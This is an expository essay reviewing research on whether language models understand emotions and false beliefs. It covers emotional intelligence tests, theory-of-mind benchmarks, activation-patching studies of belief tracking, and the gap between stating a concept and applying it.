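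In a blog post, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, Schlegel and colleagues wrote that solving and writing emotional intelligence tests reflects "a high level of conceptual understanding". This is a fair reading of ChatGPT-4's items on emotion understanding if "conceptual understanding" means being able to apply concepts to new cases, but the items aren't evidence about how ChatGPT-4 does this.

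### A biography that shouldn't matter

Fang and colleagues gave the emotion understanding test to 15 models, after removing nine items whose answers might reasonably vary between groups of people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 90B each scored 85 percent. The researchers then added a profile of an imaginary user to each model's instructions. Some of these users were wealthy and well connected, and others faced hardship, but none had any connection to the people in the test questions.

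Llama 3.2 90B fell to 65 percent when the user was privileged and 62 percent when the user was disadvantaged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell to 80 and 77 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost less than three points, and the much smaller Ministral 8B lost none, so not all models have this weakness, and it doesn't simply disappear as models get better at the test.

Fang and colleagues read the reasoning that some models wrote before answering wrongly and found that most of these models had worked the user's details into the answer. The models may have treated the profile as relevant because it was supplied, which is reasonable in conversation. No people took the test with the same profiles, so we don't know how many would have made the same mistake. But it is hard to believe that a stranger's bank balance would lower their scores by 20 points. At the very least, the process that produced Llama's 85 percent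 depended on more than what happened to the characters.

### Amy's college and the theory's labels

Gandhi and colleagues avoided published items by generating new ones. They began with a causal template in which an outcome and two appraisals produce an emotion. The researchers decided which combination of appraisals went with which emotion, and a language model then filled in the details of a story. In one story, Amy applies to college. She wants to attend either the state college or the private one, she thinks either that she can influence the decision or that it is mostly random, and one of the colleges accepts her. These alternatives make eight versions of the story. For each version, the researchers could hide the outcome, either appraisal or the emotion and ask the reader to infer it, which makes 32 questions.

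Suppose Amy wants the state college and thinks admission is mostly random, but the state college rejects her and the private one accepts her. The theory's label for her emotion is "disappointed". If she had thought she could influence the decision, it would be "frustrated". The percentages below cover all the stories of this type. The figures for people show how often one person's answer matched the majority of the others, and those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how often its answer matched the majority.

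| Hidden part | Theory's answer | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her emotion | Disappointed | 64% | 62% |
| Which college she wanted | The state college | 86% | 88% |
| Whether she thought she had any influence | She didn't | 73% | 87% |
| Which college accepted her | The private college | 92% | 87% |

Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time for the emotion and 50 percent for the other parts. Claude's higher score on Amy's influence shows only that it predicted the typical answer more reliably than a typical individual did, not that it understands her better than people do. Predicting that answer reliably is harder for people because they may get bored halfway through.

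The researchers used ten background stories of this type and ten about whether an outcome was safe and expected. They also made a second set of questions with pictures of the characters' faces, which brought the total to 1,280. All of the questions come from these 20 stories, so they are less varied than one might expect from the total. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro also took the test, and 567 people supplied the human answers. The models were worse at some inferences than at others. Claude matched the majority only 61 percent of the time when inferring whether a character considered the outcome safe, compared with 70 percent for people. Adding the faces generally improved inferences about emotions, but it reduced Claude's score on outcomes in stories like Amy's from 87 to 73 percent.

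In the stories about safety, people agreed with one another about the emotion 69 percent of the time, but with the theory's labels only 41 percent of the time. This gap makes it possible to distinguish textbook knowledge from human-like judgement. A model that only applied the theory's labels would match the majority about 41 percent of the time. To get close to 69 percent, it would have to agree with people where they depart from the theory.

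Gandhi and colleagues compare the models' answers only with the majority's, not with the theory's labels. The most informative comparison would use only the stories on which the majority and the theory disagree, and count how often a model matched each. In the results they do report, the models generally matched people's choice of emotion less well in the stories about safety than in those like Amy's, although people agreed with one another slightly more in the safety stories. The models may have followed the theory instead of people's judgments, or they may just be poor at judging safety. The labels are also an imperfect stand-in for a textbook, because Gandhi and colleagues assigned them for this study, and it is odd that they predict relief at an outcome the person expected all along.

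Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised their agreement with people by about seven points on average. Claude's score for inferring what a character wanted rose from 69 to 88 percent. It is unclear why writing out the steps would help so much if the models had only been matching each story to a stored answer.

### Rating appraisals one at a time

Bhattacharyya, Craig and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called CoRE in *Do Machines Think Emotionally?* to question models directly about appraisals. They wrote two or three example scenarios for each of 15 emotions, had GPT-4o generate more, and kept the 308 that were suitable. They asked seven models, including DeepSeek R1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to imagine being in each scenario and rate it on 16 appraisals, such as how pleasant it was, how much effort it required and who was responsible. This made 4,928 questions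 for each model.

The ratings broadly followed the theory. In all seven models, unfairness was the best predictor of anger. Guilt was associated with responsibility for what had happened, and pride with a lack of control by others. But Gemini 2.5 Flash gave hope and interest nearly identical ratings. Effort was also the strongest positive predictor of fear, which doesn't fit ordinary cases such as hearing a noise downstairs at night.

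The models disagreed about which appraisals matter most for each emotion. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared their rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The average between pairs of models was 0.28 for guilt, the highest of any emotion, and 0.02 for surprise. This is weak evidence that the models have no common understanding of emotions, because each emotion had only about 20 scenarios and some of the appraisals, such as pleasantness and enjoyment, are almost the same. Two models that rated the scenarios similarly could therefore end up with different rankings.

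CoRE also has no human ratings of the same scenarios, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues had to compare the models with the results of the 1985 study by Smith and Ellsworth on which they had based the test. A model would do well whether it had learned that study's findings or how people feel. CoRE is better for finding oddities in particular models than for showing which of the two a model has learned.

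### Filling in the feeling

*Fluent but Unfeeling*, a 2026 conference paper by Shu, Joshi and colleagues, took its correct answers from people's own descriptions of their feelings rather than from a theory. The researchers collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people said how they felt. They then hid the emotion word in each post and asked 14 models to guess it. The hidden word could be any of 251. In one post, someone who has won a role in a film feels "afraid" because the director doesn't know that they have never acted.

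GPT-4o guessed the exact word 31 percent of the time. In 39 percent of cases, its guess was at least linked to the same basic emotions as the author's word. When it was first given four similar posts with their answers, these figures rose to 36 and 44 percent. GPT-4o and other large models often made mistakes of degree or nuance, such as guessing "grateful" for "thankful" or "angry" for "furious". They also overused words like "anxious" and "overwhelmed", where people were more likely to write that they were scared, sad or tired.

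Requiring an exact match with the author's word is a harsh standard, because many of GPT-4o's "errors" were plausible readings. Three experts read 213 posts in which GPT-4o's word and the author's pointed to different basic emotions, without knowing which word was whose. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89. They thought both words fitted equally well for five posts and reached no majority on the rest. They were unanimous on only 36 percent of the posts. The experts also thought that the authors' words often fitted the details of the post better.

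RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters, guessed the exact word 32 percent of the time, matching GPT-4o. It had an advantage because it was trained specifically to fill gaps in sentences, but nobody would expect it to comfort a frightened person. Perhaps much of this task can be done using patterns among nearby words. If so, even a high score would have been poor evidence of understanding.

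### Gratitude from two sides

The most recent of these tests uses stories that no model could have been trained on. For *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 scenarios about everyday help, such as sharing an umbrella with a classmate in a downpour. In some versions the classmate is in a hurry, and in others he wasn't planning to leave anyway. The reader takes the role of either the helper or the recipient and rates, on a five-point scale, how grateful the recipient feels. The researchers compared the ratings of 48 Chinese students with those of 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

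People rated gratitude 1.3 points higher when the need was pressing than when there was no need. The difference ranged from about 1.2 to 1.8 points across the 12 models, and 11 of them showed a larger difference than people did. People also rated gratitude about 0.76 points higher when they read as the recipient than when they read as the helper, but most models showed a much smaller difference, as low as 0.05 points, and 11 of the 12 were credibly below the human figure. The exception, ByteDance's Doubao-2.1-Pro, matched people on gratitude but not on how willing the helper was or how difficult it was to help. Telling the models to answer as a Chinese university student added only 0.1 points on average.

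Need is a standard part of psychological accounts of gratitude, and the stories mention it explicitly. They don't mention that recipients and helpers see the same favour differently, so readers have to infer this. The models overstated the role of need and understated the difference in perspective, as one would expect if their knowledge came from textbooks.

A small gap between a model's ratings in the two roles could also mean that it judges recipients' feelings better than helpers do. A student in the helper's role is guessing how grateful someone else feels, and Chen and colleagues' recipients reported more gratitude than the helpers expected. A model that gives roughly the recipients' rating in both roles fails to reproduce the helpers' underestimate, but its rating is closer to what recipients report. The small gap counts against a model's understanding of recipients only if its ratings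 are also far from those reports. It does suggest that the models would be poor at predicting how helpers feel when they get more or less thanks than they expected. The researchers had also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and the models might have done better with it on.

### What each view can take from the scores

Behaviourists don't object to textbook knowledge, since a chess player who learned from a book and now plays well knows how to play. But they should give little weight to the 81 percent and much more to the new stories, where models from 2024 did about as well as people on many inferences. On that evidence, these models had much of the ability when given short stories that state everything relevant. The results with irrelevant biographies and the two sides of a favour show gaps in it, as do more open-ended tasks. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is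 fragmented* (2026) found that models good at perceiving emotions often fail to stay empathetic in conversation.

Deflationists who expected scores to collapse on unpublished items were wrong about these stories. They can reply that even a new story about a college application resembles thousands in the training text. They can also point to RoBERTa as an example of how much a model can do with word patterns. That argument is strong for guessing a missing word but weaker for the story about Amy, because changing one sentence about what she wants should reverse the answer while leaving nearly all the words the same.

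For functionalists, test scores are indirect evidence at best, but the four questions about Amy are more useful to them than Alfonso's item. A stored link from situations to feelings would help only with the question about her emotion. To answer the others, a model has to infer a desire from a feeling and an outcome, or an outcome from a feeling and a desire. It could use separate rules for each kind of inference, but a single representation of how desires, outcomes and feelings are related would be a simpler way to do it.

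## How language models solve false-belief tests

In a false-belief test, unlike in the story about Amy's college acceptance, the reader knows something that the character doesn't. Michal Kosinski set off a dispute in 2023 by reporting that language models could pass such tests. To keep the models from relying on stories in their training data, a research assistant who didn't know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote forty new ones (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, in *Understanding Large Language Models*). Some followed the plot of the Sally-Anne story, and others gave a character a container with unexpected contents. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

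### From transparent bags to adversarial stories

In one classic version of the task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes it holds chocolate. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman made the bag transparent. The character could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag held chocolate. Ullman argued that we should be sceptical by default and give failures like this more weight than a high average score. Similarly, *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted where Natalie would look for a ring that someone had moved while she was out of the room, but failed on the easier version in which she never left.

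Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed such stories a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. The models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann report that stating this step corrected many of the errors, so the models could apparently work out a character's belief once told what the character had seen. This only partly excuses the errors, because anyone who can't tell what other people see will often be wrong about what they believe.

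*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with people. According to the summary in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, the models and the people all scored near the maximum on false-belief stories, while GPT-4 beat people at recognising irony but struggled to detect faux pas. Critics replied that many of the items came from earlier publications that were probably in GPT-4's training data. Strachan and colleagues also found that adults sometimes fail altered versions of the stories, so a model's failure on an altered story is hard to interpret until people have been tested on the same story.

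Handwritten alterations cover only the changes that someone thought of. In *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), Sclar and colleagues used a search algorithm to combine events, such as characters entering, leaving, talking and moving objects, into stories that models find difficult. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9 percent on these stories and Llama-3.1-70B's to zero. These results show that the passes of 2023 didn't extend to every story with the same logic, but they don't estimate how often the models fail on ordinary stories, because the algorithm was designed to find hard ones. Sclar and colleagues trace the failures partly to poor tracking of the state of the world, which means that some models made mistakes about basic facts, such as where an object was, as well as about characters' beliefs.

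Smaller models have trouble even with plain stories. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 openly available models 192 short passages in which someone moves an object with or without its owner seeing. Only 14 of the models responded reliably to this difference. The average model was right 56 percent of the time, the best model 74.5 percent, and people about 83 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent.

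### Models that reason before answering

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses fourteen new items written on Ullman's principles, because his originals may be in recent models' training data. In four of these items, someone moves an object while a character is out, but the character could see it on returning, because the containers are transparent or because the object is *on* something instead of *in* it. The percentages below are averages of the marks for each item, which include half marks for near misses and for answers that a model later corrected.

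| Model | Four items with the moved object in plain sight | Ten other items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 90% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 85% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0% | 70% |

In one item that every model failed, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and goes out. The expected answer is that Adu will see the flower on the suitcase when he comes back. Claude predicts that he will look on the chest, and in its reasoning it calls the story a classic false-belief task. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people find this item easy because they picture the room. They may be right, but they didn't test the items on people, some of whom might well answer that Adu would go to the chest first.

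Claude made a different kind of mistake without reasoning. In one story, Jake himself puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but when the researchers asked why, it reconsidered and pointed out that Jake had just put the toys there. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind.

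Reasoning can also make a model too likely to attribute false beliefs to characters. De Haan and colleagues reprint another team's results for o3-mini on rewritten Sally-Anne stories. With little reasoning, the model scored 62.5 percent when the character's belief was false and 65.5 percent when it was true. With a lot of reasoning, it scored 99.5 percent on false beliefs and 28.5 percent on true ones. The average was 64 percent both times, so the extra reasoning only shifted its answers towards the one that is correct in the original story. With o1, more reasoning instead raised the score on true beliefs from 37 to 49 percent.

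Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, are more pessimistic. They compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, and neither kind was consistently better across three sets of questions. On the hardest set, which includes beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, o3's accuracy fell from 84 percent at the lowest level of effort to 69 percent at the highest. They attribute this to overthinking, but the limit on response length may be another explanation. Where possible, they limited responses to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so some of those errors may be answers that were cut off.

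These results show that models from 2025 can handle many alterations that GPT-3.5 could not, but they still make some mistakes that seem to come from following the familiar version of a story. Scores alone don't show how a model reaches a correct answer.

### Three explanations of a right answer

A model might have memorised false-belief stories, or at least their typical plot, and be filling in the usual ending. It might have learned a mechanism for representing what other people believe, like the one many neuroscientists think the human brain has. Or it might keep track of things and their properties using general computation that works equally well for stories that involve no minds.

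Psychologists already had a way to separate the last two explanations. If someone photographs a cat on a mat and the cat then leaves, the photograph is out of date, like Sally's belief. Anyone asked what the photograph shows has to ignore where the cat is now, but doesn't have to consider what anyone believes. Machinery that deals only with minds should therefore respond to Sally's belief but not to the photograph, while general computation should respond to both.

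Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined the internal activity of models as they tracked beliefs. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one character believes a container holds. The researchers copied internal activity from one run of a model into another and observed how the answer changed, a method called activation patching.

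In one example, the first drink in the story is beer and the second is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. The researchers copied activity into the model's run on this story from its run on another, in which tea came first and was the right answer. When they copied it from the late layers of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "tea", as expected if those layers hold the answer itself. When they copied it from somewhat earlier layers, the model answered "beer", which was wrong in both stories. The earlier layers must therefore have held something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the beer and coffee story.

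This is strong evidence against verbatim recall, because a memorized answer wouldn't change to match whichever drink came first. But looking up which drink goes with which person is useful for stories of all kinds. The step that seems closest to a theory of mind happens when the story states that one character can see the other. The model then uses a separate signal to retrieve what the observed character did and add it to what the observer knows.

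### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested the three explanations directly. They ran most of their experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model, and repeated some on Gemma-2-27B. They wrote matching prompts about beliefs, photographs and computer code:

| | Out of date | Up to date | Question |
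|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. | Alice watches Bob move the truck, then drives away. | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck. Bob then moves it. | Bob moves the truck. A photographer then takes a picture of it. | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
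| Code | `b = a.copy()`, then the program changes an item in `a` | `b = a`, then the program changes an item in `a` | What is that item in `b`? |

In the Python programming language, the line `b = a` gives the list `a` a second name, so `b` changes whenever `a` does. The line `b = a.copy()` instead makes a second list, which keeps its old contents when `a` changes and so goes out of date, as Alice's belief does.

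Sahin and colleagues patched the model's attention heads one at a time. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier parts of a text to the word that the model is currently processing, and Qwen has 1,920 of them in 48 layers. To find the heads that register whether a belief is out of date, the researchers used pairs of stories that differ in this respect but have the same right answer:

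1. In the first story, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane after Alice has left. Her belief is out of date, and the right answer is Elm Avenue.
2. In the second story, the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. Her belief is up to date, and the right answer is again Elm Avenue.
3. The researchers run the model on the first story and record the output of one head at the last word of the prompt.
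4. They run the model on the second story, but replace that head's output with the recorded one.
5. If the head carries the answer, nothing should change, because both answers are Elm Avenue. If it carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, the model should move towards Juniper Lane, where the truck in the second story started.

They measured this movement in logits, the raw scores for possible next words that a model converts into probabilities. If *J* and *E* are the logits for Juniper Lane and Elm Avenue before the patch, and *J*′ and *E*′ are those after it, the head's score is (*J*′ − *E*′) − (*J* − *E*). A positive score means that the patch raised Juniper Lane's logit relative to Elm Avenue's.

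In other pairs of stories, Alice's belief was either out of date in both or up to date in both, but the answer changed. These pairs identified the heads that retrieve the answer, which lay mainly in layers 36 to 46. They were largely different from the heads that detect an out-of-date belief, which lay mainly in layers 29 to 35. Across all 1,920 heads, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.21. When a pair differed in both the answer and whether the belief was out of date, the sum of each head's two scores correlated with its new score at 0.98. Qwen therefore seems to first detect that the belief is out of date and then retrieve the matching location.

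The researchers then compared Qwen's scores across the three kinds of prompt. The detection scores for beliefs correlated slightly more strongly with those for code (0.87) than with those for photographs (0.76). The retrieval scores for beliefs correlated more strongly with those for photographs (0.96) than with those for code (0.71).

The same heads could still carry different information in each task. To test this, Sahin and colleagues calculated the average difference in the output of 22 detection heads between out-of-date and up-to-date photographs. They then added this difference to the same heads while the model was answering questions about beliefs. This shifted the model 23.2 logits further towards the wrong answer than a random change of the same size did. The difference taken from belief prompts shifted it by 20.9 logits, and the difference taken from code by 15.6. These shifts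 are so large (20.9 logits multiplies the odds of one answer over another by more than a billion) that the small difference between the photograph and belief results means little. A signal from stories without any believer changed the model's answers about Alice as strongly as a signal from stories about beliefs.

The transfer was weaker in other directions. The signal from beliefs was 68 percent as effective as the photographs' own signal on questions about photographs, and 36 percent as effective as code's own signal on questions about code. The tasks therefore share part of this mechanism, but perhaps not all of it.

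Sahin and colleagues also tested how the first step affects the second. Just before the layers that contain most of the retrieval heads, they removed the difference between false and true beliefs from the model's activity. The retrieval heads had been drawing mostly on the truck's old location, but now drew more on its current one. Adding the difference to stories with true beliefs had the opposite effect. In the stories, the out-of-date location is always the one mentioned first, so the researchers couldn't tell from them which of the two the signal represents. They could vary the two separately in the code prompts, where the activity of the detection heads matched the difference between copied and shared lists much better than it matched any position in the text.

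### What this rules out and what it leaves open

If the model had only memorised Sally-Anne stories, we would not expect it to use the same attention heads for a Python list. The results are therefore strong evidence against pure memorisation, at least for these stories and this model. The model could still be using a learned template, because all the prompts have a similar, simple structure. But a template that covered food trucks, identity cards and computer programs would have to be very abstract. It would amount to a rule that a record made before a change keeps the old value, which is much of what anyone needs to know about out-of-date beliefs.

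The results count equally against the idea that Qwen solves these stories with mechanisms it uses only for reasoning about minds. Sahin and colleagues add that there could still be belief-specific parts they didn't find. These might be in the step before detection. A model needs only the order of events to detect whether a photograph is out of date, but for Alice's belief it also has to work out what she saw or heard, which it does with the separate signal that Prakash and colleagues found.

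This would also explain the failures on transparent containers. A model could have a good general mechanism for out-of-date information and still predict that Adu will go to the chest, because it failed to infer that he would see the flower on the suitcase. Nobody has yet shown that the errors arise at this step. Sahin and colleagues didn't try their method on the varied stories by Sclar and colleagues, or on beliefs that change more than once.

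Models have a separate difficulty with beliefs that change, and it too seems not to be specific to beliefs. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, gave six models conversations in which, for example, a customer learns halfway through that a restaurant takes no same-day bookings. The models were good at identifying what the customer believed afterwards but much worse at recalling what he had believed before. People's memories show the same kind of interference between new and old information, whether or not the information concerns anyone's beliefs.

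### Specialised regions in the human brain

People seem to process false beliefs differently from false photographs. Brain scans show that the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear, responds substantially more to stories about false beliefs than to matched stories about out-of-date photographs, maps or signs. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) treats this as the clearest case of the brain's language areas passing information to a specialised region outside them, and argues that people need this step to fully understand what they read about other minds. However, Sahin and colleagues cite work that questions the usual interpretation.

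Some researchers have used the neuroscientists' method to look for a similar region in language models. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) compared the activity of 11 models on ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories. They disabled the 1 percent of units that responded most to the false-belief stories. This harmed performance on false-belief questions no more than disabling random units did. Disabling the units that responded most to hard arithmetic did more damage.

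*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search with 1,400 stories and 20 models, and did find units that affected theory-of-mind scores more than others, but the difference was small. Disabling these units lowered scores by 0.25 on the scale of the paper's statistical model, only 0.06 more than disabling the same number of the least responsive units. It also made the models worse at tracking which object is where, which fits Sahin and colleagues' general mechanism better than a region specific to theory of mind. A third attempt, *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), found units that respond more to beliefs than to photographs, but this selectivity was less than a third as strong as other units' selectivity for mathematics.

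The best current evidence is that people have somewhat specialised machinery for beliefs and that the models tested so far have little or none, which could be one reason why people do better. Trott and colleagues found that whether a character had seen the object move affected people's answers more than any model's probabilities could account for. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* points out that if the statistics of language had fully explained people's answers, exposure to language might be enough to produce theory of mind. However, larger models did better in Trott and colleagues' study, by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and the largest had only 32 billion parameters.

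### Whether understanding belief needs machinery of its own

For a behaviourist, the internal mechanism doesn't matter. Someone who could predict where Sally would look in every variation anyone could invent would understand her belief, even if a surgeon found no specialised region in their brain. Adu's flower and the 9 percent on the adversarial stories do count against the models. A behaviourist would also want to see models use other people's beliefs in choosing what to do, as in the games that GPT-5 and human volunteers played in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

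A functionalist has more reason to care about the result, but should judge the parts by the role they play, however many other jobs they do. An accountant can use the same arithmetic for money and calories without confusing the two. A mechanism that detects out-of-date information plays only part of the role of a concept of belief, since it works equally well for a photograph. Unlike a photograph, Alice's belief will combine with her wish for tacos to send her to Elm Avenue. Qwen correctly answers where she would go, so something in it connects what she last saw with what she will do, but the experiment didn't isolate that connection. Functionalists who define belief by a scientific theory of the human mind could be stricter and require something that works like the temporoparietal junction.

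A deflationist who predicted that Qwen would rely on memorised stories was wrong, but the result supports a different deflationary argument. If Qwen uses much the same process to work out where Alice will look and what a Python list contains, its right answers are weaker evidence that it grasps anything special about minds. Sahin and colleagues say they haven't established whether the models engage in "mentalizing", or thinking about minds as such. The deflationary argument is a good reason not to infer a full theory of mind from Sally-Anne scores. It is a weaker reason to conclude that models understand nothing about belief, because noticing that someone's information is out of date is also the main difficulty of the task for a four-year-old.

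To connect these results to emotions, researchers could take the signal for out-of-date information identified with photographs, remove it while a model reads that Alfonso hasn't heard his supervisor is no longer resigning, and ask the model how he feels. If it then answered that he was miserable instead of relieved, its judgement about his feelings would depend on the same general mechanism as its judgement about where Alice will look for the truck.

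## Whether models act on what they can state

Suppose a trainee therapist can define catastrophising, the habit of assuming the worst, but fails to notice it in one client after another. We would normally say that she doesn't yet understand what catastrophising is. Behaviourists would say this because she lacks an ability, like Ryle's boy who can recite the rules of chess but can't play, and functionalists because the state behind her definition doesn't affect what she notices. Deflationists expect language models to be like her, since definitions are among the easiest things to copy from a textbook. A wide gap between what models state and what they do would therefore count against the claim that they understand, whichever theory one holds.

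### Defining a bias and spotting one

A teacher can tell from a handful of poems whether a student understands haikus, because people get haikus wrong in only a few ways. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables, for example, will make the same mistake every time. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams for people rely on this regularity. They define an interpretation of a concept by which definitions and examples it counts as valid. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that nobody with a mistaken human interpretation gets entirely right, so a person who passes it must understand the concept. But a model might have a mistaken interpretation that no human has, and answer the keystone correctly while getting other questions wrong, which they call *potemkin understanding*.

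They conclude that a test designed for people is valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. This is slightly too strong, because a test might happen to catch misunderstandings that people don't have. But somebody has to check that it does. Models outscored people on emotional intelligence tests that psychologists had validated by giving them to people.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. When they had the definition right, they still failed 40 percent of the time to produce an example that met set conditions, and 40 percent of the time to edit one as instructed. They also misjudged whether something was an example just over a quarter of the time, where guessing would fail half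 the time. (The published rate for this task is 0.55, because the researchers doubled it to make 1 equal to guessing.)

The results are less clear for the eleven psychological biases, which include catastrophising and the sunk cost fallacy. Models read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and judged whether the writer showed a particular bias. Depending on the model, 31 to 41 percent of the judgements differed from the majority verdict of three psychologists. Yet when the models had to write an example showing two biases and avoiding a third, none failed more than three times in eleven, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never failed. So the models could write examples of biases but were poor at recognising them, and we'd expect someone who understands a bias to do both. Some of the judgements that differed from the psychologists' may have been reasonable disagreements.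 For example, one post comes from a young man who worries because his girlfriend guards her phone, and it isn't obvious whether he is being unduly cynical. No comparison group of people took the same test.

The same researchers had models produce examples and later judge them. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 19 percent of its examples of biases, but o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason before answering, never did. That kind of incoherence already looks like a weakness of older models, though a model that doesn't contradict itself can still be wrong.

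### Mary and the mouldy crisps

A can of crisps has mould in it, and a shopper called Mary picks it up and walks to the checkout. This is one of 1,147 two-sentence stories that Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, gave to 21 models. They asked whether Mary knew about the mould, and whether she would pay or report it. In a third question, they told the model that she had paid and asked whether this was reasonable. Guessing would be right half the time on each question. An updated version of the study includes GPT-5:

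| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 50% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 67% | 25% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 84% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 64% | 40% |

GPT-5 nearly always identified that a character lacked information, but more than a third of the time it predicted that the character would act as if they had it. It predicted behaviour no better than Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, so the gap between the two tasks hadn't closed as models improved.

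A score of 15 percent is far worse than guessing, so GPT-4o was consistently making the same mistake. It judged Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. The word "reasonable" is ambiguous, since answering no might mean only that nobody should buy mouldy crisps. The question about behaviour is not ambiguous in this way. In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in a toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. Told to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that helping her carry it would risk a bite, and predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control.

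Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent than models across the three questions. The selection of stories somewhat favours people, because the researchers kept only stories where all three annotators agreed on what the character would do with and without the information. About two thirds of the original 3,600 stories failed this check or another. Even so, few people would probably get the questions about Emily's neighbour wrong.

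When the researchers repeated the first question and the model's own answer in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67 to 97 percent on behaviour and from 25 to 84 percent on judgement. GPT-4o improved to 83 percent on behaviour but only to 42 percent on judgement. Telling the models in general terms to consider everyone's mental state barely helped.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, retested three small open models to find out whether such models lack an ability or fail to use one they have. Llama-3.1-8B correctly recognised what characters knew in 99 percent of cases but correctly predicted their behaviour in 29 percent. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63 percent. Showing the model a solved question from the same family of stories raised the behaviour score to 66 percent but lowered its score on judgements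 from 26 to 14 percent. Both scores should have risen if the example had simply helped the model use an ability it already had.

For another set of stories, in which mental states change over time, the researchers gave the models tables of what each character was thinking and feeling. The best of the three still answered only 42 percent of all the questions correctly, so these models' errors don't come only from failing to retrieve relevant information. Models of this size are far behind the leading ones, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether larger models have the same problem.

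### An opponent who always plays rock

Predicting what someone will do and responding well to it are separate abilities. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call the first *literal* theory of mind and the second *functional* theory of mind. "Functional" here refers only to behaviour, as it does when Lin uses it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the difference between the two abilities the knowing-doing gap.

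Riemer and colleagues had models play a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who made the same move every time. They measured literal theory of mind by how often the model predicted the opponent's next move. They measured functional theory of mind by *regret*, the sum over all rounds of *r*\* − *r*, where *r*\* is the reward for the best possible play and *r* is the reward the model got. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, a player who always plays paper has no regret, and one who plays at random has an average regret of 1 per round.

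Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's move 97 percent of the time, but its average regret was 0.97, about the same as playing at random. Mixtral predicted equally well and had a regret of 0.54. A simple program that counted past moves had a regret of 0.08. The later Llama-3 70B had a regret of about 0.2 when it reasoned step by step, but it did no better when the researchers told it the opponent's next move.

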